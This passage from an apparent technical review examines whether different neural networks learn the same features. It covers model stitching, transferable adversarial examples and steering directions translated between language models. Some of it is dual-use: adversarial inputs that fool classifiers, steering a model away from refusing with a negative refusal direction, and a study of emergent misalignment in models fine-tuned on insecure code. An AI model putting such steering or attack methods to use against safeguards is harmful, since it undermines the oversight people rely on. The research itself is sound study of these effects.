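| Chance | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

When the stitch was trained to match labels, stitching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to distinguish stitched activations from those the receiver normally produces. In most cases the detectors separated the two completely. The stitch had produced unusual activations that happened to make the receiver give the right labels. The exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to their counterparts, which again suggests that early-layer results are more trustworthy.

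Direct matching should catch cases where the labels are unrelated to the receiver's own response. For a colour patch, the stitch would have to copy whatever the digit reader computes for a plain patch, which needn't correspond to the required digit. The same goes for photographs joined to a birdsong classifier. With shifted labels, the stitch would learn to leave the activations unchanged, and the network would classify a 7 as a 7. For clustered noise, there is no input to give the receiver, so nobody could train the stitch.

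It can still miss the case where the colour network is joined to a digit reader on Correlated pictures. Every red picture contains a 0, so the stitch can map the red cluster to the middle of the reader's activations for 0s and come close to the target each time. This is the most worrying case in practice, because two cues in a real dataset may always occur together without anyone noticing.

### Testing what each network ignores

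A network that classifies images by colour responds the same way to a red image of a 0 and a plain red patch, but a network that classifies by digit doesn't. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) uses such differences to detect that two networks rely on different cues.

For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender's early layers give almost the same activations as for x. The resulting image, x′, may look nothing like x. They then train the stitch on these images so that the joined network responds to x′ as the receiver alone does, and test it on ordinary images. Because the sender barely distinguishes x from x′,

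joined(x) ≈ joined(x′) ≈ B(x′)

if the stitch has learned its target well. So the joined network can agree with the receiver on ordinary images only if the receiver also treats x and x′ alike. This requires compatibility in both directions: the receiver must be able to use the sender's activations, and it must ignore the same differences between inputs.

Their receiver was a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The senders were the receiver itself, a copy with a different seed, a network that had learned its features without labels, and a network trained on photographs with added coloured pixels that indicated the class. Ordinary stitching showed high agreement in deep layers for all four, even with direct matching. With the new method, agreement for the network trained on coloured pixels quickly fell to chance.

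They also tested pixel cues that neither network had encountered in training. Ordinary stitches learned to use these cues to improve agreement. The new method greatly reduced this effect, often almost to zero, though some remained in the small vision transformer when the stitch matched the receiver's outputs. The method doesn't work if the stitch learns from the true labels, because those labels don't depend on how the receiver responds to x′.

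This method should therefore catch the colour and digit networks that direct matching misses. It doesn't apply directly to clustered noise, which has no sender and so no inputs to adjust. Low agreement is also harder to interpret than Athanasiadis and colleagues' examples suggest. The artificial images are unlike anything in the training data, and earlier studies found that ordinary networks often differ in which input changes they ignore. Two networks could therefore use the same cues on photographs and still respond differently to these images. In a larger vision transformer, output matching failed even when Athanasiadis and colleagues joined the network to itself. They acknowledge that no independent measure of true similarity exists to settle which method is right.

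### Similar for which task?

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, accept that stitching success is informative, but state precisely what it is informative about. Let Y be the label, Z a network's activations, and V the set of predictors a researcher allows. The usable information is

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

where H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach using Z, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without Z. Up to a floor of zero, the stitching penalty, measured in loss instead of accuracy, is the usable information about the label that the receiver's activations add to the sender's.

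When the ten digits are equally common, the label of a Correlated picture carries log₂10 bits of information, or about 3.3. Background colour alone supplies all of it, and so does shape alone. The successful stitch shows only that the two networks have the same information about the label. If the backgrounds were random, colour would supply 0 bits about the digit.

By this account, two sets of activations are similar for a task only if stitching works in both directions. A single stitch can succeed because the sender holds everything the receiver needs and much more. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of image networks, Almudévar and Ortega often found large differences between the two directions. Requiring both would rule out calling the networks trained on ordinary and stylised ImageNet images similar, since stitching worked well in only one direction, but it would not rule this out for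 the colour and digit networks, where stitching worked in both.

A researcher would have to change the task to separate those. Almudévar and Ortega prove that similarity on a detailed task guarantees similarity on any coarser version of it, but the reverse doesn't hold. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs are labelled with both 100 detailed classes and 20 broad ones, similarity was almost always higher for the broad classes. The most demanding task is to reconstruct the whole input, and a network that had kept only the background colour would fail it. A successful stitch on ten classes is therefore weak evidence about any feature that isn't needed to tell those classes apart.

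### How much of the agreement comes from the map

Any map fitted between two models can create some of the agreement it is meant to detect. How much it creates depends on how flexible the map is and what it is trained to do. A linear map between two lists of 512 numbers has 262,144 adjustable weights, and one between two lists of 4,096 has almost 17 million. Affine maps that transfer steering directions between language models raise the same concern.

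Restricting the stitch helps only if the restriction separates real matches from false ones. Smith and colleagues added a penalty that pushed the stitch's weights towards zero. Even when this penalty made up most of the training loss, a colour network joined to a digit network stayed at least 99.9% accurate. Penalties 10 and 100 times as strong often broke that join, but they also damaged joins between the colour network and itself.

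A rotation is much more restricted, because it can't change distances. The stitch in the example with red and green patches increased the distance between the clusters from about 1.4 to 2.2, which no rotation could do. But if two networks both place their ten classes at equal distances from one another, a rotation with suitable scaling and shifting can match the two sets of classes in any order. Even this restricted map could then join a colour network to a digit reader.

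A report of a stitching result therefore needs to give the type of map, its training target and its training data along with the accuracy. Repeating the procedure on the same data with an untrained sender gives the null baseline. Joining the receiver to itself shows how much the stitch adds when there is nothing to translate.

*Represented but misread* (2026) joined the lower layers of a language model to the upper layers of a further-trained version of the same model, and the reverse, passing the activations on unchanged instead of through a fitted map. The joined models still produced fluent text. Fitting can't have created this compatibility, but the two versions started from the same weights, so it isn't evidence that separately trained models would be compatible. The lower layers were also enough to carry a difference in behaviour from one version to the other, though the researchers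 caution that this doesn't show that those layers compute the difference.

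## Inputs made to fool one model and tried on another

Stitching needs a fitted map because two networks' activations have no common coordinates. Image classifiers all take pixels as input, so researchers can alter an image until one classifier gets it wrong, then give the same image to another classifier without a map. If the second is also fooled, the two may have learned something in common, or the change may have damaged the image so badly that any classifier would fail.

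### Changes that carry over

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs so slightly that people could hardly see the changes, yet AlexNet classified all the altered examples they displayed as ostriches.

To test whether such changes exploit accidents of a single training run, the researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on the first half, and a third network, built like the first, on the second half. They altered the test digits until the first network got every one wrong, then gave the altered digits to the other two.

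| Test digits | Error of the network trained on the same half | Error of the network trained on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Changed just enough to fool the first network | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of about that size | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The same changes, enlarged | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of the enlarged size | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The random noise is a specificity control, and it barely raised the networks' error above the roughly 2% they make on clean digits. The smallest changes mostly failed to transfer. They only just push a digit over the first network's decision boundary (the border between inputs that get different answers), so they fail if another network's boundary is slightly further away. Changes enlarged by about 60% transferred much better, and they did so more between networks trained on the same data (at least 96%) than between networks trained on different data (at most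 50%).

### Rival explanations

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that such inputs fool networks because networks behave too much like linear functions. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of 3,000 pixel values by a weight and adding the results, with weights of average size 0.01. Changing every pixel value by 0.02, each in the direction that lowers the score, reduces the score by 3,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.6, although no single pixel changes much. A second model with similar weights will respond to the same change in the same way.

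*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption behind this explanation. The networks it examined are exactly linear within small regions of the input space, and the explanation requires an image and its adversarial version to lie in the same region. The paper found that they lie in different regions, and that the networks were less linear in adversarial directions than in random ones. This counts against linearity as the cause, but different networks may still have learned similar functions.

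Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how much two networks' weaknesses overlap. For each image of a digit, they looked for perpendicular directions in which a small change would fool the first network. With two fully connected networks, they found 44 such directions on average, and 25 of them also fooled the second network. With two convolutional networks, they found 15, and only about two also fooled the second.

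They also found that two models' decision boundaries are usually close together. In most cases, even in random directions, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from an image to the boundary. A change that goes a little beyond the first boundary will therefore usually cross the second too, which fits the effect of enlarging the changes in the 2013 experiment. But this finding doesn't explain why separately trained models have boundaries so close together.

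The data must be part of the reason such inputs transfer, because Tramèr and colleagues fooled several models with a change computed without any model. They took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 and used it to shift each digit towards the other class. The accuracy of a linear model fell from 98.2% to 39%, that of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%, and that of a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%. The correct answers were still obvious to people, although some images contained a faint trace of the other digit.

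In another experiment, the researchers made transfer fail. They trained a linear model and a quadratic one, which can also multiply pairs of pixels, to distinguish 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of the adversarial examples made for one also fooled the other. The researchers then changed two central pixels in every image so that they had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The product of the two pixels now determines the label, but a linear model can't compute a product. After training on these images, both models were still easy to fool, but the changes that fooled one didn't fool the other. So a pattern in the data can predict the label perfectly without every accurate model using it.

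### Patterns that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do predict the label but that people don't notice. They call these patterns non-robust features. In their paper, a feature is any measurement f(x) of the image x, whether or not a network represents it. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and scale f to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if

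average of y · f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if, for the worst permitted change δ to each image,

average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

An invented example shows why a good classifier would rely on a feature that a small change to the input can reverse. Suppose a measurement of shape averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. A measurement of fine texture averages 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, but its standard deviation is 0.02. The table gives each measurement's accuracy when used alone, and its usefulness before and after a change of 0.1 toward the other class.

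| Measurement | Accuracy alone | Usefulness | Usefulness after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 84% | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Texture | 99.4% | 0.93 | −0.93 |

If shape and texture vary independently, the best classifier weights each measurement by its average for cats divided by its variance, which gives 1 for shape and 125 for texture. A typical cat scores 1 × 1 + 125 × 0.05 = 7.25, so the classifier calls it a cat. Lowering the texture measurement by 0.1 changes the score to 1 − 6.25 = −5.25, and the classifier calls it a dog, even though the cat's shape hasn't changed.

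This would also explain transfer. The weights of 1 and 125 come from the data, so any network that learns the task well should rely on texture, and a change that reverses the texture should fool every such network.

To show that real datasets contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that appeared to have the wrong labels:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Pick a new class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always turning dogs into cats.
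3. Alter the image slightly so that the classifier assigns it to the new class, and label it with that class. To a person, it looks like a dog with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images only.
5. Test it on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
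| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that learned from the visible shapes would learn to call dogs cats, and would get almost every ordinary image wrong. Instead, the new network classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have learned something from the small changes that also holds for unaltered photographs.

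To connect this with transfer, the researchers trained five other architectures on a set of images altered using a ResNet-50 classifier. The architectures that learned most from these images were also, when trained normally, fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five architectures is a small sample, but the result is what we would expect if transfer depends on models learning the same hidden patterns.

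Two published comments offered other interpretations of the relabelling result. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that the small changes might contain faint traces of visible features. Goh calculated that these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy when the labels were random. With the fixed rule, visible features point to the wrong class, so they can't explain the result as easily.

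Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, found that a network can learn to classify ordinary images from a completely mislabelled training set even when the images are unaltered. Wallace therefore saw the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. If so, training on the altered images may transfer much of what the first classifier had learned, rather than isolating one kind of pattern. But the new network's accuracy on ordinary images still means that what it learned is predictive.

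### Quirks of a single network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that some adversarial examples have nothing to do with patterns in the data. Nakkiran built examples that fool one ResNet18 classifier while ten others, trained from different starting weights, still give the right answer. The examples also failed to fool a newly trained network that was not used to make them.

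Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, moving every label up by one class. In the table, accuracy on the true labels measures what the new network learned from the hidden changes, and accuracy on the moved labels measures what it learned from the visible content.

| Adversarial examples | Fool the original network | Fool a new network | Accuracy on true labels after training on them | Accuracy on moved labels |
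|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Built not to transfer | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With a different limit on the size of the changes, transfer fell from 82.5% to 1.7%. Both kinds of example fool the original network almost every time, so its answers don't distinguish them, but a second network's answers do. A new network learns something about the real classes from the examples that transfer and almost nothing from the others.

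Nakkiran also showed how a quirk can arise. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and one label in ten wrong. A simple classifier can solve this and withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet18 was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on nearly every test image.

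Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result. They had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful patterns, and they thought the reply strengthened the link between transfer and those patterns. When they added Nakkiran's examples to their comparison of transfer and learning, the new point fell on the existing trend line. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) recognizes both kinds of adversarial example, and calls those that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights "adversarial bugs".

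The experiment doesn't measure how common quirks are, because Nakkiran selected for them. Failure to transfer doesn't prove that an example is a quirk either. In the task with the two central pixels, the quadratic model relied on a perfectly predictive pattern, but changes to that pattern didn't affect the linear model. The relabelling test is valuable because it instead checks whether the changes contain anything that helps to classify ordinary images. The conclusion that Nakkiran's examples were quirks rests on their failing both tests.

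Transfer can also have a cause other than a predictive pattern. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The feature directions then have to overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2, adding 1 along the first raises the reading of the second by 0.2. Slightly activating many overlapping features could therefore greatly change another feature's activation, even if the image contains nothing that feature normally detects.

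*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports about twice as much overlap between features in ordinary models as in models trained to resist adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) examined small artificial models, where transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the models' feature directions became more alike. If superposition is the cause, correlations in the data determine how features overlap, so networks trained on the same data could share weaknesses even if those weaknesses have no predictive value. Transfer alone can't distinguish this explanation from that of Ilyas and colleagues, because the training data is a common cause in both. Both explanations may be partly right in large networks.

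### Real patterns without a name

The relabelling experiment provides good evidence for three of the four claims people make when they call a finding real: that hidden patterns exist in the data, that networks use them, and that separate networks share them. It provides no evidence for the fourth, which concerns how a pattern is described, because it doesn't describe any of the patterns.

This is a problem for using transfer to check labels. If a neuron labelled "cat ears" really responds to a faint texture that goes with cats in the training set, comparing it with other networks won't reveal that the label is wrong, just as it didn't for the formal-prose feature mistaken for a medical one. A better test would be to change the texture in an image while keeping the ears. If the neuron stops responding, the label is wrong.

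Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. That may be too strong, since someone could work out what a texture detector measures and describe it, but the description might be mathematical and correspond to no ordinary concept.

The patterns could also be specific to the dataset, because the test images in these experiments came from the same collections as the training images. If most of a collection's cat photos came from websites that compress images in a particular way, traces of the compression would predict "cat" in both the training and test images, and every network trained on the collection could learn to use them.

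### Changing the input and changing the activations

According to the earlier rotation argument, changes to an image should transfer between networks much more easily than vectors added to the activations. Gupta and colleagues tested this with ten ResNet18 classifiers that differed only in their random seed, each with about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

They took 20 images of one class and looked for a single change that would make a classifier assign them to a particular wrong class. They made some changes to the pixels and others to the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9. They fitted each change to one, three, five or seven networks and tested it on others.

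Changes to the pixels worked about as well on the new networks as on the original ones, or slightly less well. Changes to the activations worked on the networks they were fitted to, but mostly failed on new ones. Making the activation changes stronger increased their effect on the original networks without improving transfer.

Layer 1 was a partial exception, as changes to its activations sometimes carried over in part. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the networks' representations may not have diverged as much by that layer. Layer 1 also keeps the layout of the image, which is the same for every network, so part of the effect may depend on where in the image a change falls.

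Fitting a change to more networks didn't seem to help either, and a simple calculation suggests why. Suppose seven networks are each sensitive to one direction in their activations, and the seven directions are perpendicular. A vector that points equally along all seven has a cosine similarity of 1/√7, or about 0.38, with each, so it affects every network. In a layer with 512 dimensions, its cosine similarity with an eighth network's direction would typically be around 0.04. The vector works on the seven networks only because it was built from their directions, and the networks need not have anything in common. Researchers who report that a direction works in several models should therefore test it on at least one model they didn't use to find it.

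These classifiers had the same architecture and training data, so differences in those can't explain why the internal changes failed to transfer. A different seed was enough to prevent direct transfer in the later layers. Similarly, text inputs made for one language model sometimes work on others, but changes to internal activations rarely do.

### Classifiers trained to resist

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Recent experiments found that networks that rely less on brittle hidden patterns have more weaknesses in common, whereas we might expect them to have fewer if transfer came only from those patterns.

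In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 architectures in this way. They then made adversarial examples for four small architectures and tried them on eight larger ones, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. The table gives the larger networks' average accuracy on 2,000 altered images, so a lower figure means more transfer.

| Network the examples were made for | Accuracy of adversarially trained networks | Accuracy of ordinary networks |
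|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Comparing the two columns is misleading because adversarially trained networks are less accurate even on unaltered images. The 36 in this study classified between 50% and 72% of those images correctly. But the tested networks are the same within each column, and examples made to fool adversarially trained networks were more effective in both.

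To explain this, Awad and colleagues looked at which pixels most influenced the networks' answers. For a photograph of an ostrich, an adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied more on feather texture and patches of background. They propose that many networks use the visible parts of an object, so a change that disrupts those parts affects many networks. Their evidence for this is a few example images.

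An earlier paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), also found that examples made to fool robust classifiers transfer better, but explained this slightly differently. It proposed that the small patterns that fool ordinary networks are usually entangled with larger, visible ones. If so, disrupting the larger pattern would disturb the small ones too, which could be why examples made for robust networks also fool ordinary networks.

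The changes in the 2025 experiment were fairly large, up to 16 steps on the 255-step scale of pixel brightness. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that such changes may simply spoil the image. A test that counts any wrong answer as a success would then overstate how much the networks have in common. (Gupta and colleagues avoided much of this problem by counting only one chosen wrong answer.)

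With changes of at most 4 steps, examples made for one of four adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures fooled the others 5.8% of the time on average. Examples made for an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary classifiers 2.8% of the time. The difference is larger relative to the direct rates, because adversarially trained classifiers are much harder to fool directly. Examples made for one of them fooled that same classifier between 14% and 42% of the time, compared with 100% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Transferred examples fooled each adversarially trained classifier roughly a tenth to a third as often as examples made for it.

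Wang and colleagues also mapped, for each image, which pixels would raise or lower a classifier's error if made slightly brighter. The maps of ordinary classifiers had almost nothing in common, but those of adversarially trained classifiers agreed to some extent, even across architectures. This confirms the overlap but does little to explain it, because a small change will necessarily affect two classifiers similarly if their errors respond to the same pixels in the same direction.

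Architecture alone can't explain the agreement. Examples made for an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, and examples made for the adversarially trained one fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. Training method is therefore another possible common cause, along with data and architecture. Two adversarially trained classifiers may agree because their training made both rely less on brittle patterns and more on the visible object. A researcher who finds the same "ostrich head" feature in both should also look for it in an ordinary classifier, though its absence there might only mean that the ordinary classifier recognises ostriches by their feathers.

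## Steering directions carried from one model to another

A steering direction is defined in the coordinates of one language model, so to try it in another, researchers usually have to translate it with a map fitted between the two. If the translated direction changes the second model's behaviour as intended, the two models may represent the same property. But steering strongly enough in almost any direction also changes behaviour, so the result is weak evidence without controls.

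### Computing and translating a direction

At a given layer, the usual direction for refusal is the difference of averages introduced earlier:

v = average activation on refused prompts − average activation on answered prompts

While the model generates text, researchers replace the activation h at that layer with h + αv. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from refusing.

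Often v can't be added to another model's activations because the two lists of numbers differ in length. Google's Gemma 2, for example, has 2,304 numbers per token in its 2-billion-parameter version and 3,584 in its 9-billion-parameter version. Even when the lengths match, the coordinates usually don't correspond. By the earlier calculation, a direction copied between two randomly rotated networks keeps only a few per cent of its effect.

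An affine map turns an activation h from the first model into hP + b, where P is a matrix and b is a fixed offset. Suppose refused prompts average (3, 1) in the first model and answered ones average (1, 2), so the steering direction v, the first average minus the second, is (2, −1). Suppose also that the map sends (x, y) to (y + 5, 2x − 3). The two averages become (6, 3) and (7, −1), and their difference is (−1, 4). The offset b cancels in the subtraction, so researchers can translate a direction with P alone. Adding the original (2, −1) to the second model's activations would push them partly the wrong way, since its cosine with (−1, 4) is −0.65. The map also changes the direction's length from about 2.2 to 4.1.

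### Maps within a model family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues fitted affine maps between a smaller and a larger model in each of three model families in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025). For the Gemma 2 pair, they used 180,000 passages of web text, or about 23 million tokens. They trained each map to reproduce the other model's activations, which makes the map less prone to false positives than one trained on labels.

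The first step was to stitch the early layers of each model to the late layers of the other. The table gives the next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

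GPT-2 small joined to GPT-2 medium predicts as well as GPT-2 small alone, so Chen and colleagues fairly describe that result as close to the original models' performance. The other five joined models are clearly worse than either of their parts. When Gemma 2 2B feeds into Gemma 2 9B, the typical probability of the correct token is about 2.5 times lower than in the 9B model alone. Translating the small model's activations to the large model and back worsened performance by less than 1%, but this is weak evidence that the models are similar, because a map into a larger space can be reversible even if the two models have nothing in common.

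SAEs also reconstructed activations much less accurately after translation. The share of variation that the SAE failed to reconstruct rose from 21% in the smaller Gemma model to 42% in the larger one, and from 11% to 39% for GPT-2. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because the translated SAE can read and write at most 2,304 of the larger Gemma model's 3,584 dimensions. Simple probes transferred better. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70m was about as accurate on translated Pythia-160m activations as a probe trained on Pythia-160m itself.

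Chen and colleagues computed a steering direction for each of 20 European languages by subtracting the average activation on English text from the average on text in that language. They mapped each direction into the new model, chose a new strength for it, and counted how often the model answered 163 English prompts in the intended language. Without steering, the model did so at most 1% of the time.

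| Language | 2B model, own direction | 2B model, direction from 9B | 9B model, own direction | 9B model, direction from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

The experiment did not test random directions as a control, but this matters little for the German result, because steering with a random direction is very unlikely to make a model write German. The French result shows that a model's own direction can be an unreliable standard for comparison. The 9B model can clearly be steered into French, so its own French direction must have been a poor one.

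Each model's own direction for Czech worked about half the time, so the transfer failures can't mean that the models lack one. Chen and colleagues fitted the map on web text and found that languages more common in web text transferred better. Distorting a direction that rarely matters in that text adds little to the average error the map was fitted to minimise. Refitting the map on text with more Czech would test whether this explains the failures.

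Steering directions for making chat models follow formatting instructions also transferred weakly. Chen and colleagues suspect the map was again the cause, because its training text contained none of the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation.

A map between models can be fitted without activations. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map between two models' unembedding vectors for 100,000 tokens. A model compares these vectors with its final residual stream to score each possible next token. They then used the map to carry directions for behaviours such as sycophancy from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version. Because the map was fitted without prompts, it can't have adapted to the prompts used to test the behaviour.

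The method requires a shared vocabulary, so Lee and colleagues tested it only within model families. They found that token vectors had similar layouts across sizes of GPT-2 and Llama 3, but much less similar layouts in Gemma 2, which they left out of the steering tests. Yet German and Spanish directions transferred well between the Gemma models in the other study, so a poor match between token vectors doesn't rule out transfer between activations.

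In both studies, the two models in each pair came from the same family and probably shared much of their training data. A direction that transfers under these conditions could still be mislabeled because of something both models learned from that data.

### A rotation between two families

Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, carried directions from Gemma 2 2B to models from other developers, using a labelled SAE dictionary for Gemma as the reference. They ran 500,000 text samples through Gemma and the other models and recorded each feature's highest activation in each sample, which avoids having to align different tokenizers. They compared five kinds of map between models, including ordinary linear regression and an orthogonal map, which in effect allows only rotations and reflections.

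To compare translated directions with native ones (directions computed in the target model itself), they chose ten concepts, such as gardening, and had a language model write between 136 and 171 example texts for each. From these they computed one direction in a Llama 3.1 8B chat model and another in the Gemma dictionary, which they translated. The model that wrote the examples also judged whether the steered text expressed the concept. If r₀ is the share that does so without steering and r is the highest share at any of the strengths tried, then

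faithfulness = 100 × (r − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

For example, if steering raises the share of texts about gardening from 10% to 46%, faithfulness is 40. These are the averages over five layers of the Llama model:

| Direction | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Native | 37.8 |
| Translated with the orthogonal map | 32.2 |
| Translated with linear regression | 4.6 |
| Random | 2.5 |

The translated directions scored only 5.6 points below the native ones and far above random ones. After each steering step, Puri and colleagues rescaled the activation to its original length, so no direction could succeed just by making activations larger. However, the score doesn't measure fluency, so a text that keeps repeating "garden" could count as a success. Puri and colleagues could also have checked whether the gardening direction increased mentions of cats and dogs, another of their concepts.

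A map fitted by linear regression failed with the same models, concepts and text. Someone who had tried only that map might have concluded that Gemma and Llama represent these concepts differently.

The orthogonal map also worked better when fitted on more data. In a separate test, the researchers used texts about a concept to find the Llama feature for it, with a score of 1 meaning that the right feature always ranked first. The map scored 0.36 when fitted on 1,000 samples, 0.85 on 10,000 and 0.97 on 500,000.

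### A direction for emergent misalignment

Models fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, sometimes start to misbehave on unrelated prompts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) tested whether a direction for emergent misalignment transfers between four small models from different families, with 1 to 3 billion parameters each: Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Ministral 3.

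Syed fine-tuned all four models on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. For each model, the direction was the average activation of the fine-tuned version minus that of the original on the same 115 prompts. Subtracting this direction from the fine-tuned model's activations should undo the change. To test this, a text-pattern matcher counted how many of the 115 responses contained code or something like it. The matcher made no errors on 60 responses checked by hand, but it measures only one symptom, so a model that gave dangerous advice in plain prose would count as repaired. Fifteen of the prompts belong to a category called "coding", although the prompts were supposedly not about coding.

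Native directions reduced the count by 21 to 51 responses. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random vectors of the same length changed it by at most 2, which is strong evidence that the effect depended on the direction. In Gemma, one of four random vectors reduced the count by more than a control should.

Syed presents another control as proof that the direction reflects the content of the training data. When Qwen was fine-tuned in the same way but on secure code, a direction computed by the same method separated the two versions of the model no better than chance, with an effect size of 0.0. This result is suspicious, because any fine-tuning that shifts the average activation should produce a measurable difference. Perhaps the secure-code weights weren't active when Syed recorded the activations.

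Syed then translated the directions with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, and tried all 12 combinations. The table shows how many fewer responses contained code. It orders the models by the effect size Syed reports for each native direction.

| Target model | Native effect size | Native direction | From Gemma | From Qwen | From Ministral | From Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
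| Gemma | 614.4 | 21 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen | 95.5 | 38 | 43 | – | 1 | 0 |
| Ministral | 24.0 | 38 | 20 | 25 | – | 0 |
| Llama | 18.6 | 51 | 23 | 46 | 13 | – |

Six translated directions reduced the count by 13 to 46, and some seem about as good as native ones. (The reduction of 13 is close to the noise. Llama's count without steering was 72 in one run and 83 in another.)

Each of the six had three controls: a random vector, a vector perpendicular to the translated one, and a direction from the wrong layer or the wrong source model. A control failed if it achieved at least half the translated direction's reduction. Of the 18 controls, 16 failed. Without these controls, the study would have looked like good evidence that four model families share a direction for misalignment.

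### Were the translated vectors longer?

Syed suggests that the target models are sensitive to disturbance near the misalignment direction, so many different vectors suppress the behaviour. But random vectors with the length of the native direction did almost nothing in the same models. In Llama, a random vector of that length removed at most 2 code responses, while a random vector with the length of the direction translated from Qwen removed at least 23. The model, layer and prompts were the same, so the obvious difference is length. An unlucky draw could explain this result in one model, but the same thing happened in Qwen and Ministral.

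Syed doesn't report the vectors' lengths, but the effect sizes give some indication of them. The paper calls these effect sizes Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. The direction translated from Gemma to Llama has a reported value of 222.9 and separates the two groups with 87% accuracy. A true Cohen's d of 222.9 would put the groups so far apart that accuracy would be essentially perfect.

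The figures make more sense as raw differences, which grow with the vector's length. Let v be Llama's native direction, which is also the difference between the two group averages, and let u be the translated one. The two effect sizes are then v·v = 18.6 and v·u = 222.9. Since v·u can't exceed the product of the two lengths, u must be at least 222.9/18.6 ≈ 12 times as long as v. By the same reasoning, the direction translated from Gemma to Ministral is at least nine times as long as Ministral's own.

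The steering results follow the same order. Every translation that worked went from a model with a larger native effect size to one with a smaller effect size, and all six that went the other way failed. Syed describes Gemma and Qwen as "donors" and Llama as a "receiver". If the effect sizes are raw differences, the donors are the models with the longest directions. If exactly one translation had worked in each pair of models, and which one was random, the chance of all six pairs following this order would be 1 in 64. A fitted map also rescales vectors, so long directions may not stay long, but the simplest reading is that the successful translations were the ones that pushed the activations furthest.

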